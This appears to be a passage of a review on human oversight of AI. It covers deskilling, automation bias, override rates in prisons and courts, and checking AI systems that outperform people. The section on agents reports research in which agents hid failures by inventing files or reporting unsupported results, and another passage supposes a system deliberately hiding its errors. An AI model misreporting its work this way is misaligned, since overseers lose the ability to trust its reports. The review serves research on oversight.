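*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, fits this explanation. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

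| Doctors | When researchers measured unaided work | Found a growth before AI | Found a growth later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | On AI-free days, while AI was in use on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | After AI was gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | After AI was gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may go away once the AI is removed. This would be reassuring about doctors' abilities but less so about oversight, because an overseer normally works while the AI is in use.

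The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning the job, and had been for almost two years on average by then, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm. They found growths in 39.5% of patients with the AI on, but after it was removed, their rate was not reliably different from what it had been before they used it. The AI therefore helped them while it was on, but didn't clearly improve their own skill.

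Other colonoscopy studies are more favourable to AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses research by Okumura and colleagues on more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at one Japanese centre. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. However, some of the researchers had developed the AI tool, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and included only six people.

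*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that doctors in the Japanese study found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often *without* the AI. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group examined without it. The letter suggests that the tool draws doctors' attention to small, harmless growths and away from dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. If this explanation is right, the doctors still had the skill but the AI interfered with their use of it, and practice without the AI wouldn't fix that.

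Evidence from other professions is thinner. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant users did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill needed to oversee an AI's code. This shows that people learned less from a new task with AI, but doesn't show that they lost an old skill. The article also describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

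Deskilling is therefore a reasonable worry but not yet an established effect of AI on experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, likewise treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study. None of the colonoscopy studies measured how often doctors noticed a growth that the AI had missed, which is the figure that matters most for oversight. None tested whether training prevents a decline. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

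### How often, how varied and with what feedback

The most specific training schedule in this research is the 20 minutes a week that airport screeners spent on computer-based training, or about 17 hours a year. Researchers tried this schedule, but the studies don't show whether 20 minutes a month would work nearly as well, or how quickly screeners would get worse if they stopped. A radiologist might need less practice because they already look at scans all day, and a caseworker who rarely calculates a payment by hand might need more.

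Planting errors in live work adds to the workload. The first letter experiment used one planted display for every five ordinary ones, and the others used one for every three. Even at the lower rate, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would have to read ten more, which few hospitals would have time for. Fewer planted scans might still help, but Becker and colleagues give no minimum, and they think the timing and mix of planted images could matter as well as their number.

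The argument for varied practice is stronger. Practice cases should include every type of error the employer cares about, and more than occasionally, because detection improved only a little for a target that made up a fifth of those planted. The examples within each type should also differ, as the screeners' guns and knives did. Employers should add new types of error soon after they are discovered and after each major update. The evidence doesn't show how to schedule training for errors that nobody has discovered.

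Overseers should get feedback right after each practice case, and it should always show them the errors they missed. It should also cover correct outputs they rejected, which airport scores usually leave out. In work where the truth emerges late or never, this requires practice cases whose answers experts have already settled.

How much work people should do without the AI is the least certain part. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without it during the second period, far more than most employers would accept, and their adenoma detection rate in those procedures still fell. If the AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. But doctors who overlook an adenoma in ordinary work usually don't find out. Unaided practice on recorded cases, with feedback on every miss, might work better.

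An employer could find out how often its overseers need to practise by randomly dividing them into three groups after training and retesting one group after one month without practice, another after three months and the last after six. The test would need to include correct outputs as well as errors, including some errors of a type they hadn't practised. If the six-month group did as well as the one-month group, practising twice a year would be enough for that tool, at least until its next update.

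## From noticing an error to overriding it at work

Suppose regular practice has worked, and a radiologist suspects a small bleed on a scan that the CT tool has marked clear. The radiologist still needs a few minutes for a second look, an earlier scan to compare, permission to reject the tool's finding, and perhaps the nerve to wake a senior colleague. If any of these is missing, the patient may go home untreated despite the training.

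*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting evidence within their reach, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Most of the training discussed so far teaches people to look for such evidence, which addresses the weak form, but overseers with the strong form already know about it.

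Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. Nobody can verify a target in that time, so the paper attributes the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system rather than to automation bias.

Training affects some of the obstacles between doubt and override much more than others.

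| Obstacle | What training can do | What the employer has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Teach overseers where to look first | The number of cases per shift |
| Effort of correcting | Make the steps familiar | The number of steps |
| Authority | Rehearse rejecting outputs and calling for help | Who may decide, and whether managers back them |
| Blame | Teach overseers to record their reasons | Whom the organisation punishes, and for what |
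| Targets | Very little | What the organisation counts and rewards |
| Independent information | Teach which source would settle a doubt | Whether overseers can see that source before deciding |

A caseworker who doubts a fraud flag risks more blame by overriding it than by accepting it. If the flag later proves right, overriding it was the caseworker's own mistake, whereas accepting a wrong flag was only following the system's recommendation. Training that helps caseworkers notice more wrong flags makes them face this choice more often, but doesn't make overriding safer for them.

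### When correcting takes more work

The clearest experimental evidence is about effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables and marked each suggested figure as correct or incorrect. Some participants, chosen at random, also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to click.

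Participants who had to enter the value corrected fewer figures and let more wrong ones stand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite this result when discussing automation bias. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click, and a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference.

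The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to override anything, right or wrong, which in signal detection terms is a shift in response criterion. Whether that does harm depends on the job. Four of the seven figures on which the researchers scored participants were wrong, far more than most employers would tolerate. If a tool is wrong on only 5% of scans, a little extra effort could reduce the total number of errors by discouraging people from overriding correct results on the other 95%. A hospital that considers missed bleeds much worse than unnecessary second looks should still make overriding easy.

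Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they did. The bonus may have been too small, or the participants may already have been trying their best.

Beck and colleagues also varied the start of the task, making the first three figures all wrong for half the participants and all right for the others. This had no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven. In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, by contrast, a single early wrong diagnosis made students more careful. One possible reason is that the Berlin students saw an alarm light stay red after a wrong repair, while the crowdworkers had to notice the errors themselves. The tasks differed in many other ways, but the results are consistent with the view that staged failures need feedback to work.

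Participants corrected 82% of figures with a spelling error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Every screen listed these rules, but many participants apparently couldn't apply them. Practice could plausibly help with this, whereas removing a step from the correction process would not.

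The researchers had surveyed 1,230 participants about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Scepticism was also linked to accuracy. Sceptics were more accurate because they let fewer wrong figures stand, though they also rejected more correct ones. This does not show that training should make people sceptical, because the researchers did not experimentally change people's attitudes, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

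If effort discourages corrections, Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the AI's outputs and others correct the rejected ones. In a welfare office, one caseworker could flag a doubtful payment and another could recalculate it, so flagging would create no extra work for the first. This takes more staff time, and they did not test it. Their experimental task was also short, so effort could discourage corrections more at the end of a long shift.

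### Overriding for the wrong reasons

An overseer who finds it easy to override an AI may still do it badly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany between June and August 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a sum entrusted to them to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did.

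The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. They told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

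Despite the warning, the professionals were about as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. There was no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether the warning had any effect. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. A bias against Italian applicants persisted with the fair AI.

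These professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so an override log would have made them look like very active overseers. Yet most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and their overrides did not prevent the generic AI from making their decisions more discriminatory.

The professionals' own preferences explain part of this. Before the task, each had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, including by gender and nationality, and these preferences influenced their choices. The influence was equally strong in all three groups, so the AI did not change it. An override could therefore reflect the professional's existing preferences rather than a mistake they had found in the AI's reasoning.

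Professionals whose pay depended on applicants' results also had a financial reason to accept the generic AI's discrimination, because it predicted those results more accurately than the fair AI (about 91% against 85% in the researchers' tests).

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals described their role. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Training can supply guidance and feedback, but it is unlikely to make a recruiter reject a discriminatory ranking that the company wants them to follow.

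The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This seems right when, as in the experiment, people have had no practice at spotting discriminatory advice and have no financial reason to reject it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training, clearer rules on overriding, and regular monitoring of decisions for bias.

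### Override rates in prisons, police stations and job centres

Records from real workplaces rarely show whether an override was right. Organisations most often report how frequently their staff depart from the system's output.

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2010 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff rate the prisoner on 10 or 43 items, and a program uses a fixed formula, not machine learning, to calculate whether the risk is low, medium or high. AlgorithmWatch's 2021 article *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 750 people worked with the system daily. About 100 of them were "validators", who decided whether the calculated level was appropriate. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, said the validators agreed with the algorithm "in 95% of cases,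 if not more".

Camps did not say how many cases this figure is based on. El Periódico (2021) reported that 7,873 prisoners had been screened as of November 2021, but this is not the denominator, because staff reassess prisoners about every six months.

Spain's police have used VioGén nationwide since 2007 to assess the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be assaulted again. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish inmates not to be automatically monitored in fear of AI Act*, it has been used in at least six million cases. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that in 95% of cases, officers kept the risk level the system assigned.

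The rate was even lower in Poland, where from 2014 to 2019 job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred.

The override figures for all three systems may have explanations other than symbolic oversight. Prison staff supply the ratings from which RisCanvi calculates a risk level, so when they agree with the result, they are partly agreeing with their own ratings. A Polish clerk who recorded someone's answers could also have influenced the profile before the computer calculated it, and the record would then show no override.

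People may also agree with an algorithm because it has corrected them. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested this with a more accurate version of RisCanvi. Participants read 11 cases and estimated how likely each person was to return to prison for a violent offence. Those who then saw the algorithm's estimate could revise their own. Domain experts, most of them professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department, revised 37% of their predictions, compared with about 26% for crowdworkers and 13% for data scientists.

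The revisions generally helped. Before revising, the 68 domain experts and data scientists had an average 64% chance of rating a person who reoffended as riskier than one who didn't. Afterwards, the average was 71%. The groups were small, and few of the differences were statistically significant. Prison staff who behaved like this would agree with the algorithm at a high rate and make better decisions, but the improvement would come from the algorithm's advice and would not be evidence of whether staff could catch its mistakes.

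A low override rate limits how many errors staff could have corrected. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 report in which RisCanvi rated 77% of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11% of the prisoners reoffended. Among 1,000 prisoners, RisCanvi would have given a medium or high rating to about 380 who did not reoffend and a low rating to about 25 who did. If validators changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings, they could have corrected at most one in eight of these errors.

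This calculation is rough, because officials have revised RisCanvi since 2014 and the 95% figure comes from a later period. "Error" is also a harsh word for a medium rating given to someone who never reoffended, since the validators may have had no information that would have let them predict this. But the calculation does show that people who change one rating in 20 can't be a strong safeguard against a tool that is wrong this often.

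To find out how good a safeguard staff are, the prisons would need to record what staff thought before they saw the rating, why they changed it and what happened afterwards. Gemma Galdon Clavell, head of Eticas, which also audited RisCanvi, told Euronews (2024) that there is "no measurement and no inside data" on how people handle the algorithm's suggestions.

Martínez Cristóbal takes a more definite view, arguing that automation bias and pressure to be cautious lead professionals who use VioGén and RisCanvi to set aside their own judgement, which makes the AI Act's oversight requirement ineffective in practice. The pressure is plausible, because a validator who lowers a high rating may have to answer for any crime the prisoner later commits, while one who leaves it unchanged probably won't have to explain why a harmless prisoner stayed in prison. But the article relies on legal texts, technical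 evaluations and institutional documents, which can't establish how many wrong ratings staff noticed and left unchanged.

Reporting whether overrides raised or lowered ratings would help. If validators often raised ratings but rarely lowered them, even though the tool mostly erred by rating prisoners too high, fear of blame would be a likely explanation. Training validators to recognise these errors would then achieve little unless the prison service also protected those who corrected them.

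An override rate also leaves out people for whom the system produced no output. In February 2025, the Catalan newspaper Ara reported on a study of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents. Of these, 5,785 (79%) had no valid risk assessment, so staff had no rating to check.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges have more authority than most overseers to override a tool's recommendation, and they often do. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, and made release without payment the default for people with a low or moderate score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

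These judges clearly did more than approve the score's recommendations. But their departures from it could mean that they knew something important about a defendant, accepted less risk than the legislature did, or feared headlines about someone they had released. Only the first reason improves on the score's prediction, and the rate of departure alone can't show which reason applied.

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they report that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also systematically lenient towards young defendants, whose scores tended to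 be high.

This leniency looks like a series of wrongful overrides if the only aim is to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less culpable. The score measured risk, not culpability, so a judge could accept its prediction and still have a good reason to be lenient. An evaluator would have to decide which aims count before calling any of these decisions an error, and a course on interpreting the score would not settle that.

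Studies of this kind also can't fully control for what else changes when a court adopts a score, which, as Portela and colleagues point out, makes it hard to isolate the score's effect. Even so, the contrast with the Spanish systems shows that staff who almost always agree with a system and judges who often depart from it can both fail to improve its results.

### How the law recognises a token review

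The GDPR restricts *solely* automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor quoted by AlgorithmWatch, says the rule has "a big hole" for systems like RisCanvi because their output informs the administration but doesn't bind it.

European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines revised in 2018, which still apply. The person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automated results without actually influencing them, the decisions still count as solely automated. In the UK, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret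 a recommendation and to consider other relevant factors.

These tests concern what the reviewer does and can do, and none sets a minimum override rate. This is sensible, because an employer could meet a quota by having staff reverse outputs at random.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach on 4 April 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and the company said that specialists in its risk team had then reviewed their cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. The company had not spoken with the drivers personally before deactivating their accounts, and it had not explained what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

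Better training could have addressed only part of this. Training records might have answered the court's question about the reviewers' knowledge, but the reviewers also lacked the drivers' side of the story, which was probably their best source of information independent of the software. A driver might have had an innocent explanation for a route that looked fraudulent, and even a well-trained reviewer would not have heard it without asking.

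Uber had to show the court that its reviewers had done something substantial. The court did not have to work out how the software had affected each reviewer's thinking, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider hard to prove. Other employers can prepare to show the same by recording what evidence a reviewer consulted, whether the reviewer contacted the person affected, and the reasons for the decision.

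Such a record can show that a review barely took place, but not whether a review was done well. For example, the Berlin students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis would have had excellent records.

A high rate of agreement can nevertheless have legal consequences. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Evidence that staff almost always follow a score could help show that the lender draws strongly on it, even if staff are usually right to follow it.

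### Similar missile systems, different training

Two US military services run similar automation in different ways, which allows an unusual comparison. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. According to Kahn and colleagues, both have modes where people identify the targets, modes where the system identifies them and people decide whether to fire, and modes where the system fires unless someone stops it.

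The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total aboard coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved the attack on a misidentified target.

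Those operators had formal authority to refuse. Jovchevski and colleagues add that investigators found the operators had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong but still complied with its classification, which makes this a possible case of strong automation bias. More practice of the same kind might have made matters worse, because crews who rehearse fast approval get better at it.

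The Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A training manual from 1991 warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction. But this approach has its own risks. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

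Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build a bias towards or against automation into their training and rules. The accidents fit that conclusion but are weak evidence for it. The Army and Navy differed in training, staffing, rules and the threats they faced, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. When the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance, it also found fault with the system's displays and software. The Navy's manual was published in 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so we can't use it to establish how that crew had trained.

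There is also no count of how often crews of either system correctly rejected or correctly followed its advice. A few famous disasters can't establish which service oversees its automation better. A fairer test would randomly assign crews of the same system to different training, then put them through the same simulated attacks, with friendly and civilian aircraft among the targets and some of the system's identifications deliberately wrong.

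## Checking an AI that is better at the task

The students in the Berlin spacecraft experiments could always find the right diagnosis if they opened the right readings and read them attentively. But an overseer who is worse at the task than the AI system can check everything carefully and still reach the wrong answer. Training such an overseer to doubt the AI more often could easily do harm.

### When the overseer is usually the one who is wrong

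In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% and the physicians scored 36%, although the physicians could consult reference materials. The study did not compare MAI-DxO with the specialists who would normally handle such cases.

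On more typical cases from US emergency departments, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. The study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A hospital study is planned.

If a physician with this accuracy oversaw the system on 100 emergency cases, and the two made mistakes independently, the cases would divide roughly as follows.

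| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 38 | 42 |
| AI wrong | 9 | 11 |

A physician who replaced the AI's answer whenever their own was different would correct nine errors and introduce 42, reducing the number of right answers from 80 to 47. The total would be 47 regardless of how the physician's and the AI's mistakes overlapped, because the final answer would always be the physician's own.

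The physician could still raise the result to 89 by overriding the AI in only the nine cases where the physician alone is right. Even with some mistakes, overriding could help. If the physician overrode the AI in six of those nine cases and in three of the 42 where the AI alone was right, the result would be 83. The physician therefore has to recognize the cases in which their own answer is more likely to be right than the AI's. There would probably be fewer than nine cases where only the physician is right, since cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for physicians too.

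Diagnosis also requires a stricter override condition than the one given earlier for yes-or-no outputs, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't supply the right one. If the physician's replacement diagnosis is right only half the time, the physician must be more than eight times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one, rather than more than four times.

A hospital could help its physicians learn when their doubts about the AI are informative by recording every case where they disagree with it and what the diagnosis turned out to be. The records might show, for example, that physicians are usually right when a patient's condition has changed since the AI last received data, in which case they could practise on such cases. If they were usually wrong about rare diseases, they would need to learn to defer to the AI on those.

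### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how professionals use advice from an AI that is better than most of them at the task. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate how likely it was that each patient had certain abnormalities. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

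The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it rated the first as more likely to have it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' would have raised this to 88%. But seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

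Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that there was no abnormality.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

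final log-odds = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × the radiologist's own log-odds

Log-odds express probability on a scale where independent pieces of evidence add up. An ideal decision-maker would give their own judgement and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each, and count only what the AI adds to the evidence already considered. The radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. They also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

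Here is an invented example of this second mistake. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist treats it as further evidence of the abnormality. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist's estimate rises from 40% to about 50%. But the AI's lower estimate is probably based on the same shadow, so it may be a reason to lower the radiologist's estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's estimates were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised theirs on average, while the ideal decision-maker in the model would have lowered them.

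A course that only warned these radiologists about AI errors could make them give the AI even less weight and lose some of its benefit in cases where it was confident and usually right. The warning also wouldn't teach them that they and the AI had looked at the same evidence. It might help in uncertain cases by making them react less to estimates that mislead them, so its overall effect is hard to predict. The experiment did not compare different kinds of training.

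Before the experiment, these radiologists read about the AI's performance, saw its estimates for 50 example patients, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. So the main problem doesn't seem to be that they didn't know how good the AI was.

Training may work better if it targets people's confidence in themselves. In Agarwal and colleagues' online fact-checking experiment, participants also responded too little to an AI, almost entirely because they overestimated how precise their own information was. When they said they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Training could have people estimate how likely they are to be right, then show them their score next to the AI's. A later analysis by Daniel Martin found that the radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained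 more from the AI. This is a correlation, so training may not produce the same benefit.

These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the physicians and students in earlier experiments accepted planted errors. A radiologist can make both mistakes, giving an AI too little weight overall but still following it in the cases where it is least informative.

### Looking for evidence that the AI is wrong

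People who know less about a subject may have little choice but to rely on the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people recruited online to answer difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the AI, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always correct. It correctly answered three of the four questions each person received.

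On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. After talking to the AI, they were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. All had received tips on how to question it, such as asking for specific facts first, so the experiment can't show whether the tips helped.

Half the participants also prepared by reading two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer, before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, which was not a reliable improvement. The participants who prepared this way did better on the questions the AI got wrong, with no clear loss on the ones it got right. This result is promising, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The preparation also made people's stated confidence a less accurate guide to whether they were right.

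Some participants caught the AI by asking about the same point in different ways until it contradicted itself. An overseer could practise this, but it works only if the AI's mistakes are inconsistent. A more capable system might give the same wrong answer every time, or deliberately hide its errors.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by the AI. They scored 73% and the others 74%, so the list didn't help. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

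People became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so a freelancer who verified several of them might have felt reassured without checking the one that made the answer wrong.

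Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to establish that seeing the AI's answer lowered the freelancers' scores, but the result shows that a person could find the right answer to most of these questions online.

Training could teach people to identify the claim an answer depends on and look for evidence against it. For a Lojban translation, that might be the meaning of a single word. Neither experiment tested this kind of training, and the AI-written list shows that giving people questions to investigate isn't enough. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they make fewer errors, and the remaining ones are probably harder for a layperson to recognise.

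Expertise therefore changes what an overseer needs to learn. The radiologists needed to give more weight to a system that outperformed most of them, while Recchia's participants needed a way to find the system's mistakes, so a single course on "critical thinking about AI" could help one group and harm the other.

### Agents that work faster than anyone can check

An AI agent can be hard to oversee even if each of its actions is simple. Suppose an agent processing welfare claims takes 300 actions an hour, and a caseworker needs 30 seconds to check one properly. Each hour of the agent's work would take two and a half hours to check. Practice is unlikely to make the caseworker fast enough to keep up, so a caseworker who has to approve every action will approve most of them without a proper check.

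People respond by looking for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when no test covers the part that went wrong.

The agent's report may also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files, reporting unsupported results or replacing a source they couldn't open with another. A caseworker who reads only the agent's summary would see a completed claim. To find the problem, they would have to check the action log, which records what the agent did.

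Practice could concentrate on that comparison. Mitchell and colleagues mention a test in which an agent is given an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits failure. A trainer could mix false reports from such tests with honest ones and have caseworkers use the log to tell them apart. The caseworkers would learn which kinds of claim in a summary need checking and where in the log to check them.

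This would be useful only if the caseworker had time to open the log at work. The welfare office could let the agent take harmless, reversible steps freely and require approval for the few that are hard to undo, such as stopping a payment. If only three of the 300 hourly actions needed approval, the caseworker could spend several minutes on each. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a serious mistake.

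### Tasks that don't require beating the AI

An overseer who can't reliably improve on the AI's answers may still be able to do other useful work. Four tasks look easier to train people for than judging every output, though none of these experiments tested such training.

**Spotting inputs outside the system's range.** A radiologist doesn't have to read X-rays better than an AI to notice that the patient is a child and the tool is meant for adults. Trainees could practise on blurred images, missing data and patients unlike those the system was tested on. The radiologist experiment excluded children and poor-quality images, so it doesn't show how the AI or the radiologists would handle them. Even a strong clue may not be enough, as with the mismatched graphs in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study. Software can check some of these things, such as a patient's age, more reliably than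 a person can.

**Using information the AI lacks.** The radiologists' gain from clinical history is the best evidence that information the AI lacks can help people check it. Trainees would need to know what the AI has received, so that they don't count the same evidence twice. For instance, the AI already has a shadow on the X-ray, but not a cough that appears only in the doctor's notes. This advantage may not last, because a developer can add the notes to the next version. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

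Auditors can take a small random sample of outputs and spend far longer on each than anyone could during live work. They can consult specialists or, in medicine, wait to see what happens to the patient. If 1% of an agent's actions are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty action, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But if auditors recognise only half of the faulty actions, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls to 78%. Practice with seeded errors could make audits more sensitive by helping auditors recognise more faults. Audits usually reveal a problem with a system after some harm has happened, so they can't replace advance approval of irreversible actions.

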